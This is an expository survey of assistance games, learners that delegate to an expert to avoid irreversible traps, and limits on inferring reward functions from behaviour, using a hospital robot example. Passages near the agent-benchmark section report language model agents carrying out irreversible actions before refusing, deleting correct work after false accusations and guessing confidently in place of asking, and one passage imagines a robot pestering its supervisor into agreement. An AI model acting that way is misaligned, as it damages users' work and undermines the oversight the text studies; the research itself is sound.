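A robot that expects to be taught reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have placed the first block on top, since only that shape has a block there. A first block at the side must then mean the wide shape. The person loses nothing by signalling this way because the order of the blocks doesn't matter. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when the person can signal every goal distinctly without losing anything, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy. The robot needs about as much computation to find that strategy as it would if it already knew the goal.

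The example also illustrates Milli and Dragan's ranking. If 80% of people want the tall shape, the pairs build the right one this often:

| | Person teaches | Person just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects teaching | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

In this example, a robot does better by expecting people to teach if more than half of them do. If 70% teach, as in Milli and Dragan's data, a robot that expects teaching would succeed 88% of the time. But their participants also departed from the teaching model in ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example involved no real people. The signal is also fragile because, with these starting beliefs, a person who imagines a literal robot would prefer one order only if they allow for it making occasional errors.

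### People without a finished reward function

The game gives the human a complete θ at the start, but people may have only partial preferences, formed in familiar situations. Suppose a ward manager tells the robot that speed is what matters, and repeats this when asked again. If the robot assumes that the manager knows the whole reward function, it has little reason to ask anything else. But if it assumes that the answer is based on ordinary nights, it should ask about cases where speed conflicts with something else, such as patients' sleep.

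Inverse reward design is a partial solution, because it treats a written reward as conclusive only for the situations its designer considered. It still assumes there is a true reward to recover, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) says the designer "knows implicitly". That assumption may be accurate enough for a delivery robot, but it is riskier for a powerful system that treats a confident estimate of the reward as final.

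Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a person may not have a complete utility function. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If so, a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, would have to rank outcomes that have no true ranking. Spizzirri grants that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other methods, but the robot is uncertain only about which utility function the person has, and cannot represent the possibility that there is none.

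Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, answer part of this objection within the framework. In their version, the robot can act, do nothing or defer to the person. Deferring is also the basis of methods that delegate dangerous choices to an adviser. They prove that the robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational person. If the person makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the person wants.

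Forced choices can make a sensible person look unreliable. A ward sister who cannot say whether a late sample is worse than waking a patient may choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the inconsistency as error and so have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore let people say that two options are incomparable, and represent their values with several utility functions.

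Spizzirri replies to proposals of this kind that the robot must still act when values conflict. It can weight the values, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, and he argues that asking does not scale. A porter's robot could reasonably ask, since such conflicts might come up only a few times a night, but a system that faced thousands an hour would need a rule for most of them, and somebody would have to choose its weights.

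He also objects that a capable system changes the world in which people formed their values. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change from round to round, but their guarantees hold only if earlier rounds don't influence the changes. They prove fundamental limits on what the partners can learn when preferences respond to past play.

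## Keeping the expert on call for dangerous choices

A delivery robot starting work in a new hospital wing must leave the lift lobby through one of two unmarked doors. One opens onto a passage that makes every later delivery quick. The other opens onto a stairwell, where a fall would end the robot's deliveries for good, so it can't learn by trial and error which door is safe. If the robot takes the left door with probability p, its chance of falling is p when the stairwell is on the left and 1 − p when it is on the right. At least one of these is a half or more, so in at least one of the two layouts the robot's expected loss is at least half the reward it could have earned.

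Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The bottom of the stairwell is a trap, a state from which the robot can never recover what it has lost. Most reinforcement learning theory avoids traps by assuming that the learner can restart or make up for any mistake. Some results judge the learner only on how well it acts from its current state, so a robot at the bottom of the stairs counts as a success because no action available there would do better. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms designed to do well by this standard in a wide range of environments eventually enter every trap they meet, because they keep trying actions at random.

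Kosoy argues that for any task people can already do, somebody knows how to avoid the traps, and the difficulty is getting that knowledge into the machine. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, so the expert stays on call instead. The learner acts alone when it is confident. Otherwise it delegates, meaning it lets the expert choose one action and watches what they do.

### How often to call the porter

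In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy's 2017 post, only the expert knows the environment and the reward function, which makes the setting a special case of an assistance game. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the environment and the reward, and updates their probabilities as it watches. Before each step, it calculates each action's expected loss over the whole future. If an action's expected loss is below a threshold, the learner takes that action, and otherwise it delegates to the expert.

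Kosoy scales the total value of a run to lie between 0 and 1, and sets the discounting so that roughly the next t steps matter. A single step's reward then adds about 1/t to the total, while falling into a trap near the start loses close to 1. The expert's reliability β works much as in the Boltzmann-rational model. An action that lowers the total value by Δ must be less likely than the best action by a factor of at least exp(βΔ).

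The main theorem requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3). A discussion under the post explains where the exponent comes from. A lower threshold means more calls to the porter but less loss from mistakes the learner makes alone. To balance the two, one can write the threshold as t^(−1/x)/β and look for the best x.

When the learner acts alone, it loses at most about the threshold at each of t steps, which adds up to

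t · t^(−1/x)/β = t^(1 − 1/x)/β.

Each delegation loses around 1/β, because the expert is exponentially unlikely to make mistakes that cost much more than that. To count the delegations, note that the learner delegates only when more than the threshold is at stake. Rival hypotheses then give the expert's choices probabilities that differ by about β times the threshold, or t^(−1/x). The information in one observed choice grows with the square of that difference. Since a finite list of hypotheses leaves only a finite amount to learn, the learner needs at most about t^(2/x) delegations, and they lose

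t^(2/x)/β

in total. Raising x cuts the loss from delegation and increases the loss from acting alone. The two are equal when 1 − 1/x = 2/x, so x = 3, and each loss is then t^(2/3)/β. They vanish in the long run only if β outgrows t^(2/3).

The number of delegations is also of order t^(2/3). The table gives it without constant factors and shows what the border case β = t^(2/3) requires of the expert.

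| Horizon t | Delegations | Share of steps | Odds of earning a step's reward over missing it | Chance of choosing a trap, relative to the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1.11 to 1 | about 10⁻⁴³ |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 1.01 to 1 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴³ |

The theorem therefore allows many mistakes in ordinary choices but almost none that lead into a trap. The porter can choose between a good route and a bad one almost at random, but must almost never open the stairwell door.

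Kosoy illustrates this with an example in which one action leads into a trap, one earns nothing and one earns a point. An expert who barely meets the condition earns only a little more than half of the available value, because they often choose the action that earns nothing. The learner delegates for a while, notes which action the expert chooses most often, and repeats that one forever. It earns nearly all of the available value, more than it would by always delegating.

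One reader objected that an expert of this kind always has some chance of entering a trap, so the learner should expect to lose a fixed share of the value. Kosoy replied that the expert's policy depends on t, so the expert becomes more careful as the horizon lengthens and the chance of a trap shrinks towards zero. This answers the mathematical objection, but a real porter doesn't become more careful because the hospital plans to keep its robot for longer.

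### Corrupted experts and experts who only have beliefs

The expert can also stop being a useful guide. Someone might tamper with the channel that carries their advice or take their place, or the machine might manipulate them. Kosoy calls such states corrupt. The theorem allows for them if the learner can avoid them for a long time without giving up much value. The expert must also be extremely averse to them, and act as if the learner would pursue the worst possible outcome after entering one. For example, a robot might be able to pester a tired porter until they agreed to anything. A porter who was still alert would take great care to avoid that, and the robot would learn to do the same. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concedes that this demand on the expert is generally much too strong, because by the time corruption occurs the learner may know enough to detect it and carry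 on alone.

If the expert has only beliefs about the environment, the learner can still do as well as those beliefs allow, provided it assumes that they are calibrated. This means that things the expert considers 90% likely happen 90% of the time. The robot will still fall if the porter is 90% sure that the left door is safe but the stairwell is behind it.

Kosoy argues that nothing better is possible in general. If the same action leads into a trap in one world and is essential to success in another, and nothing observable distinguishes the two worlds beforehand, no method can guarantee a good result in both. The corollary offers a way to give the learner everything the expert knows without anyone having to write it down as a prior.

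### A learner that can see its own reward

The expert's task becomes much easier if the learner can observe the reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* introduced this version in October 2017, and Kosoy gave a sharper analysis of it in 2019. In every state, the expert must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must take an action that is best in the long run with a probability above some small ε. A porter who never opens the stairwell door and uses the quick passage one time in twenty would meet both conditions. In an environment without traps, even an expert who chose at random would qualify.

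The algorithm works in short stretches. At the start of each, the learner draws a hypothesis about both the environment and the expert's habits at random, in proportion to its current probability, and begins to follow the best policy for it. The learner drops hypotheses that become very improbable. Before every action, it checks whether the expert might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the expert never enters traps. If the expert would never take the action under even one of these hypotheses, the learner delegates to the expert.

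The learner's average reward per step approaches the best possible, even if the expert's own reward is poor. With an effective horizon of t steps, the number of delegations grows only as t^(1/4), which is about 6 for a thousand steps and 32 for a million. The average loss per step shrinks as t^(−1/4), to about 18% and 3%. These figures again leave out constants, and both bounds also grow at least as fast as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses that is a factor of 1,000, and if the other constants are 1, the bound on the loss is uninformative until the horizon passes a trillion steps.

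### Pessimism and precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the assumption of a finite list of states and hypotheses. Their learner also sees its reward. It keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It then follows the policy whose worst result across those models is best. A learner that plans this way would never explore, so it also estimates how much reward the expert might obtain. The more this estimate exceeds the worst-case reward of its own policy, the more likely it is to hand control to the expert. It always does so when every policy it considers might earn nothing.

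In the long run this learner does at least as well as the expert, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and is simple enough for the learner's models to detect, such as a robot cutting off the ward's oxygen. If the learner is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause that event, even if nobody has described the event to it or called it bad.

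The proof uses a model that agrees with the truth until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event occurs, this model and the true model make the same predictions, so observations cannot change the ratio of their probabilities. A sufficiently pessimistic learner therefore always includes this model among those it considers, and regards the event as ruinous. The pessimism required depends on the prior. If the true model starts with a probability of 1% and the ruinous one is a thousand times less likely, then 99% confidence requires the learner to consider models that cover 99.99999% of its belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the expert could act alone for a while first, which would raise the probability of the true model.

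The learner is an ideal one that no computer could run outside very simple settings, and the results don't show how long it takes to catch up with the expert. The expert can also remove the protection against a dangerous action by taking that action first. Once the porter has cut off the oxygen, by mistake or for a good reason, the theorem no longer gives assurance that the robot won't do the same.

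### Catastrophe without Bayesian beliefs

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without Bayesian inference, which is rarely feasible in complex environments. They leave out ordinary reward and study only how to avoid catastrophe. The payoff of each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step. A learner that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk at each of a thousand steps has only a 37% chance of surviving them all, so a low average risk is not enough, and the total risk has to approach zero. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

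The learner decides when to ask by comparing its situation with earlier ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalisation. If s and s′ are two situations, π(s) is the expert's action in s, and μ(s, a) is the payoff of action a in s, then for some constant L

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

Advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The porter's response to a trolley on the left of the corridor is probably still safe if the trolley is ten centimetres further on.

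This is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a learner that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the expert never would. They divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, and the learner can't use the safe action in one section to work out the safe action in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1. A wrong action then carries an average risk of one in 40,000. A learner that asks 1,000 questions still has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it acts wrongly about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

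The expert's policy must therefore have some pattern. The positive result assumes that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, as usually measured by the VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy matching each possible combination of answers. If this assumption holds and the situations are not too concentrated, both the total added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the learner asks the expert go to zero.

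Plaut and colleagues extended this in 2025 to a learner that must also earn reward, in a world with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. They start from a standard algorithm that predicts the expert's action and is told after every step whether it was right. They let it ask only at random moments and learn from those alone. Asking k times less often in this way multiplies its errors by at most k. Then they add a safety check, which compares the current state with those where an earlier check made the learner ask and the expert took the action the learner now proposes. If none of those states is within a distance ε, the learner asks and does what the expert does. It can therefore make a mistake only when one of them is within ε, which limits the loss from that mistake to Lε.

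The remaining step needs no change to the algorithm. One wrong action can spoil all the steps that follow it, so the loss of reward over T steps is at most T + 1 times the total harm from mistakes that the safety check allows. If that total goes to zero as T grows, the average loss per step does too. For example, over a million steps, with states described by two numbers and all constants equal to 1, the learner asks roughly 100,000 random questions and makes about 10 mistakes. With ε = 0.01, the total harm is 0.1, so the loss of reward is at most about 100,000, or a tenth of a point per step.

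The number of questions and the lost reward both grow roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. When n is large, this is barely slower than growing in proportion to T.

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Share of the first million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10⁶ |
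| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

A robot that knows only its position on one floor has a two-dimensional state, but a robot with a camera has a state with thousands of dimensions, and for that robot the theorem guarantees nothing within any realistic working life. This is because the learner needs an example near every state it might visit, and the number of examples required rises exponentially with the number of dimensions, n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a stock of recorded demonstrations could remove much of the need for questions. They also acknowledge that the learner has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. For example, a 3.1 mm tumour on a scan resembles a 3 mm one, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the distance between them has to reflect that jump.

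These guarantees compare the learner with the expert, not with the best possible policy. If the learner falls down the stairs when the expert takes the quick passage, its regret includes all the reward it could have earned afterwards, but it has no regret if it falls by following the expert. Kosoy's 2019 learner can outperform a mediocre expert because it sees its reward, whereas this one only learns what the expert does.

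Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies how well a learner can do through caution alone, with no expert to call. The learner may do nothing or follow a fixed baseline policy, and some mistakes are irreparable. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to discover where the baseline policy is useful, so no algorithm can succeed. A cautious learner can succeed when its situations are independent draws from one distribution, but this guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

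### Experts who miss traps

The obvious objection is that no human expert avoids every trap. Kosoy agrees in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, calling the paper's requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". Kosoy adds that it rules out the most important use of such a system, since nobody needs an AI to prevent catastrophes that the expert can already avoid.

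Kosoy's corollary about beliefs is a partial answer, since it requires the expert only to act sensibly on their beliefs, not to be right. A later variant weakens the requirement further. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019), this variant lets the learner mitigate catastrophes that the expert could not have mitigated alone.

A harder form of the objection is that an expert who is safe when working alone may not be safe when they step into somebody else's plan. If an AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor, an expert who knows nothing about reactors can't tell which next step is dangerous. Kosoy has suggested that the expert keep a diary of their reasoning. The expert would never build a reactor without writing an explanation of how reactors work, so a learner that stays within what the expert might do would have to write one too.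 Nobody has yet turned this idea into a theorem, and it depends on the expert understanding the explanation.

Cohen and Hutter argue that people may be very unlikely to cause a complicated disaster by accident, yet fail to recognise the sequence of actions that leads to it when a machine proposes one. An expert who takes over and acts is therefore safer than one who watches and vetoes. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI at all where mistakes are irreparable and no almost perfectly safe expert exists. A porter in their own hospital is plausibly that safe, but this is much less plausible for anyone supervising a system in surroundings that no human has dealt with before.

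### Whether learners ask in time

Even a perfect expert can't help if the learner calls too late. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. In 1,000 test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and run to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the expert.

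Asking for help when the agent was unsure of its next action always improved its score. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. An agent that asked at random moments did significantly better, because some of its questions came early. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation did no better than asking at random. The agent's internal state apparently did not represent the coin, since the agent could succeed in training by running right. A helper that saw the full picture and was trained on the test levels asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in sight and never otherwise, which shows how much the agent could gain from better timing.

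Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. The learner mastered its training tasks alone and had access to the expert only during the test. No method did best in more than 3 environments, and in several, asking for help at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods. In 10 environments, a policy trained with access to the expert and the test conditions did substantially better than any practical method. Detectors of unfamiliar situations, which the 2025 theorem relies on, did worse than simple measures of the learner's confidence in 10 environments. The experts were programs and the episodes restarted, so neither experiment tested real traps.

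Learning from earlier requests seems to help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot's alerts on records of how useful past interventions had been. The robot explored more efficiently and raised fewer unnecessary alerts, which helped novice operators without hindering experienced ones. The quality of the expert matters too. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) compared several methods that let a learner consult an existing controller, and deliberately degraded that controller. Some methods collapsed when the controller was badly tuned. One did worse than learning with no expert when the expert was nearly as good as the learner could have become alone.

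Language model agents also have trouble judging when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and let the agent ask a simulated person about them. With all the facts supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the programming tasks within three attempts. When it had to notice the gaps and ask, it solved 39% and 9% of them respectively, and the three other models tested did worse on both. The models most often filled gaps with confident guesses. Training a smaller model with rewards for relevant questions improved its questions and its results, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), agents that learned when to consult a stronger model did so in only 4 to 9 of 24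 types of situation. On one benchmark, more than half of the consultations came just before the agent delivered its result, and on another, 82% came while it was still reasoning.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carry out an irreversible action and only then say that they refuse to do it. The supervisor can also cause the damage. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a user falsely accuses an agent of a mistake, and the agent deletes or reverses correct work. The experimenters blocked destructive operations unless the agent cited evidence from the files or a user confirmed a second time. The agents still often confessed to mistakes they had not made, but they damaged correct work about 72% less often. This check doesn't rely on the agent recognising that it can't handle a situation, but somebody must know in advance which operations are destructive. This is easy when the operation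 is deleting a file, but impossible when it is opening an unmarked door.

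## Whether behaviour can reveal a reward function

In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who sees only optimal decisions can work out what they optimise. Suppose a learner has watched the porter long enough to know the probability of every action in every state. It also needs to know the behavioural model, which is the rule that turns the porter's reward into those probabilities, because no amount of watching can determine the reward without it. Once the learner knows the model, only limited ambiguity about the reward remains, and watching the porter in other buildings can reduce it.

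### What a known behavioural model leaves open

An expert who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about their reward function than a perfect one. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a perfect porter does. But a Boltzmann-rational porter with that reward would take each corridor half the time, so one who takes the long corridor on nine trips in ten must have a different reward.

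Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what each kind of data leaves open. Even the complete policy of a Boltzmann-rational expert fits many rewards, and one reason is potential shaping. Take any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number and is zero where the task ends. Then replace the reward R with

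R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. On entering a state, the learner gains γ times its potential. On leaving, one step later, it loses the whole potential, but discounting shrinks that loss by the same factor γ, so the two cancel.

This example has three states: the laboratory, the short corridor and the ward, where the trip ends. The long way leads from the laboratory to the ward in one step, with a reward of −3. Entering the short corridor takes a minute and disturbs the patients, which gives a reward of −4 if w is 3. Walking on to the ward takes another minute. γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in the short corridor and 0 elsewhere.

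| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory to ward, long way | −3 | −3 |
| Laboratory to short corridor | −4 | −4 + 9 = 5 |
| Short corridor to ward | −1 | −1 − 10 = −11 |
| Return of the long way | −3 | −3 |
| Return of the short way | −4 − 0.9 = −4.9 | 5 − 9.9 = −4.9 |

The shaped reward makes entering the short corridor attractive and leaving it very unattractive, but it does not change the return of either route. A porter would therefore behave the same way with either reward.

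Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measure how much freedom remains. Their expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varying their actions, which again leads to an exponential choice rule. If λ is the size of the bonus, T gives the dynamics and π is the expert's policy, the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

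where the sum runs over all next states s′ and v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v is a possible account of how much the expert expects to gain from each state onwards. Behaviour reveals only the sum of immediate and later rewards, so the learner cannot tell how the expert divides it. With 1,000 states and four actions in each, there are 4,000 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 3,000 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the other 1,000 are free.

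### When harmless ambiguity becomes harmful

In the original building, a robot that maximises the shaped reward picks the correct corridor, but it may not if it plans with a different discount factor. With γ at 0.5, the short way scores −4.5 under the true reward and −0.5 under the shaped reward. The long way still scores −3 under both, so the robot with the shaped reward would now take the short way and wake the patients.

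A change in dynamics can also make the learned reward wrong. Potential shaping is safe in every environment with the same discount factor, provided the learner has the right shaped reward for every possible step. But the formula for f averages over next states using the old building's dynamics. Suppose the robot has learned that turning into the short corridor is worth 5, and builders then extend the ward so that the same turn leads straight into the ward. The turn still takes a minute and disturbs the patients, so its true reward is −4 and the long way is still better. The robot makes the turn because it expects 5, and it never has to take the step that scored −11.

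Skalse and colleagues describe another ambiguity, S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose a trolley blocks the short corridor on half of all trips, and the true reward for going that way is −5 whether or not it is blocked. A reward of 95 when the corridor is clear and −105 when it is blocked has the same average, so it fits the porter's behaviour equally well. If the hospital removes the trolley, a robot with this reward will expect 95 from every short trip. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the dynamics change, one can pick any values for the actions in the new environment and some reward will produce them while still fitting all the old evidence.

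The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action. It shows what is consistent with the data, not what a learner will usually infer. A learner that knows the general form of the reward has far less to work out. With β known, the porter's trips gave a single value of w only because the learner already knew that the reward was −1 per minute and −w per disturbance.

If the robot has to act in a new building without more data, it needs some way to choose among the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, review the options. Picking one of these rewards arbitrarily often fails in new environments. Preparing for the worst one can make the robot too cautious, and the calculation is hard. Averaging over the rewards is a compromise, but the result depends on the prior. Lazzati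 and Metelli show that a common prior, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some expert policies more probable than others before the learner has seen any data. They derive priors without this bias, but these give the robot no new information about the porter.

Comparisons between clips can fully distinguish the true reward from the shaped one. Suppose a ward sister compares a clip that ends inside the short corridor with one of a complete long trip. Under the true reward they score −4 and −3, so she would tend to prefer the long trip. Under the shaped reward they score 5 and −3, which would reverse her preference. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the supervisor's errors follow the exponential rule exactly, unlimited comparisons between clips of every length determine the reward of every possible step. The sister must also judge only what each clip contains,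 and people may find it hard to ignore what they expect to happen next.

### Watching the expert in more than one environment

A learner that can only observe behaviour can try to tell two possible rewards apart by finding an expert in different circumstances. Suppose a second porter has the same reward as the first but is less patient, with a γ of 0.5. In the three-state example with β = 1, both versions of the reward predict that the first porter takes the long way on 87% of trips. For the second porter, the true reward predicts 82% and the shaped one predicts 8%, so a few days of observation would show which version is wrong.

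Cao and colleagues prove that two such experts are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on behaviour, if their discount factors or dynamics differ sufficiently. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn it into the same new reward. This happens in the three-state example, where a bonus for everything the porter does at the laboratory door raises the value of both routes equally, whatever the discount factor, so neither porter's behaviour reveals it. The bonus would matter if a robot could choose whether to go back to the laboratory.

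With more actions and more varied effects, such coincidences become rare. But Cao and colleagues warn that if the two situations are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows both discount factors and the size of the bonus for variety. It is already hard to find two porters who want the same things, and measuring their discount factors adds to the difficulty.

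A learner that can choose the situations can learn much faster. Suppose a faultless porter has a w of 3.2, and the learner knows only that w lies between 0 and 8. In a building where the quiet route adds 4 minutes, the porter takes the short one, so w is below 4. In four more buildings, the porter accepts delays of 2 and 3 minutes but refuses delays of 3.5 and 3.25, so w must lie between 3 and 3.25.

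In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) use this kind of binary search for every state at once. In each task the person can stay where they are or move to a reference state, and the learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. The choice shows whether the person's own reward for that state is above or below a certain level. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate each of them to within 0.01, no matter how many states there are.

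Outside a laboratory, the learner usually has to take tasks as they come. Amin and colleagues therefore also study a learner that proposes a policy for each new task and sees a demonstration only if its proposal is worse than the person's by more than ε. With d unknown reward weights, it makes at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, or about 1,065 if d is 10 and ε is 0.1. They also prove that the number must grow at least in proportion to d in the worst case. The bound doesn't guarantee that the learner ever finds the reward. If the same task keeps coming back, the learner can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more, which does no harm until the task changes. Amin and colleagues assume that the person's demonstrations are optimal and that the person notices every serious mistake.

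### Choosing what to teach

A supervisor who knows the reward can choose environments for the learner. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if the possible routes there don't vary in every way that matters to the reward. For example, if every route through a building passes the same number of sleeping patients, the learner can't infer w from demonstrations or comparisons of complete trips.

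Their method lists every constraint on the reward that feedback in the available environments could supply. It picks a small set of environments that covers the whole list, then picks the feedback to give in each. They tested it on two kinds of simulated grid, with 50 layouts of each, and held back 10 of each for the test. Learners taught this way lost no reward on the held-back layouts of the first kind and almost none on the second, while learners given the same amount of random feedback lost more. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards most when the learner got only five pieces of feedback, because each demonstration rules out many alternatives, but comparisons did so better when feedback was unlimited.

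The teacher in these experiments knows the exact reward and the dynamics of every training layout, and never makes a mistake. The method therefore helps a person communicate a reward they already know. A porter who has never quantified w could not use it in its current form.

Teacher and learner may also perceive different things. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) describes a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best policy is to go right and move back and forth between the last two cells, which averages 0.75 per step in the long run. Suppose the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. Going left and moving between the first two cells looks the same to it, but averages −0.75. The teacher can limit the loss by demonstrating a worse policy, moving between the middle cell and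 the one to its right. The learner can then at worst move between the middle cell and the one to its left, which averages −0.25.

Haug and colleagues measure this danger by the teaching risk. Let w* be the true weights on all the features, scaled to length 1, and let the matrix A turn the full list of features into what the learner perceives. The teaching risk is

ρ = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

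ρ is the length of the part of w* that the learner cannot perceive. In the five-cell example, ρ is 1, the largest possible value, because the middle cell carries no reward. If the learner could also recognise the last cell, ρ would fall to 0.77. When the learner exactly matches the teacher on everything it perceives, their true returns differ by at most ρ times the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies.

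The teacher can reduce the risk by giving the learner a new feature, such as a sensor that detects sleeping patients. In simulated grids, choosing the feature that lowered ρ most worked much better than choosing one at random. The bound was very cautious, and learners with a high teaching risk often did well. Calculating ρ requires knowing w*, so a robot can't use it to discover that it is missing a feature. Haug and colleagues also prove, under a technical condition, that whenever ρ is above zero, the truly best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. A robot that cannot detect patients would see the porter spend an extra minute on every trip and might conclude that the porter was making mistakes.

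### When the behavioural model is unknown too

Whether the porter is making mistakes is the harder question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner. The learner sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, since a planner can ignore the reward and produce that policy regardless. A porter who always takes the long way therefore fits all of these descriptions:

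| The porter's planner | Reward for long and short trips | What a robot serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | −3 and −5 | Take the long way |
| Perfectly wrong, always choosing the worst option | 3 and 5 | Take the short way |
| Habit, whatever the reward | 0 and 0 | Take either |

Observing the porter in new buildings doesn't help, because a perfectly wrong porter who enjoys delays and disturbances makes the same choices in every building as a rational porter who dislikes them. The binary search would find 3.2 for both, without showing whether the porter wants fewer disturbances or more.

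If a robot cannot rule out the opposite reward, compromising cannot guarantee it a loss below half the maximum. Its loss under a given reward is the gap between its return and the best possible return. If the true reward is the opposite one, its loss is the gap between that same return and the worst possible return. The two losses add up to the full range between worst and best, so at least one of them is half the range or more. For example, a robot that takes each corridor on half its trips loses 1 point per trip under either the first or the second row of the table, where the most it could lose is 2.

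When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols to the program, so "rational and wants quiet" and "perfectly wrong and wants noise" are almost equally simple.

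The explanation that the porter acts from habit is at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Any explanation contains the porter's policy, because applying its planner to its reward produces that policy. A short program can then turn the policy into the habit explanation, which consists of a planner that always follows the policy and a reward of zero. If the simplest explanation takes a million bits and the short program takes 200, the habit explanation takes at most 1,000,200. The same reasoning applies to the explanation that the porter is perfectly rational and wants to do whatever they do.

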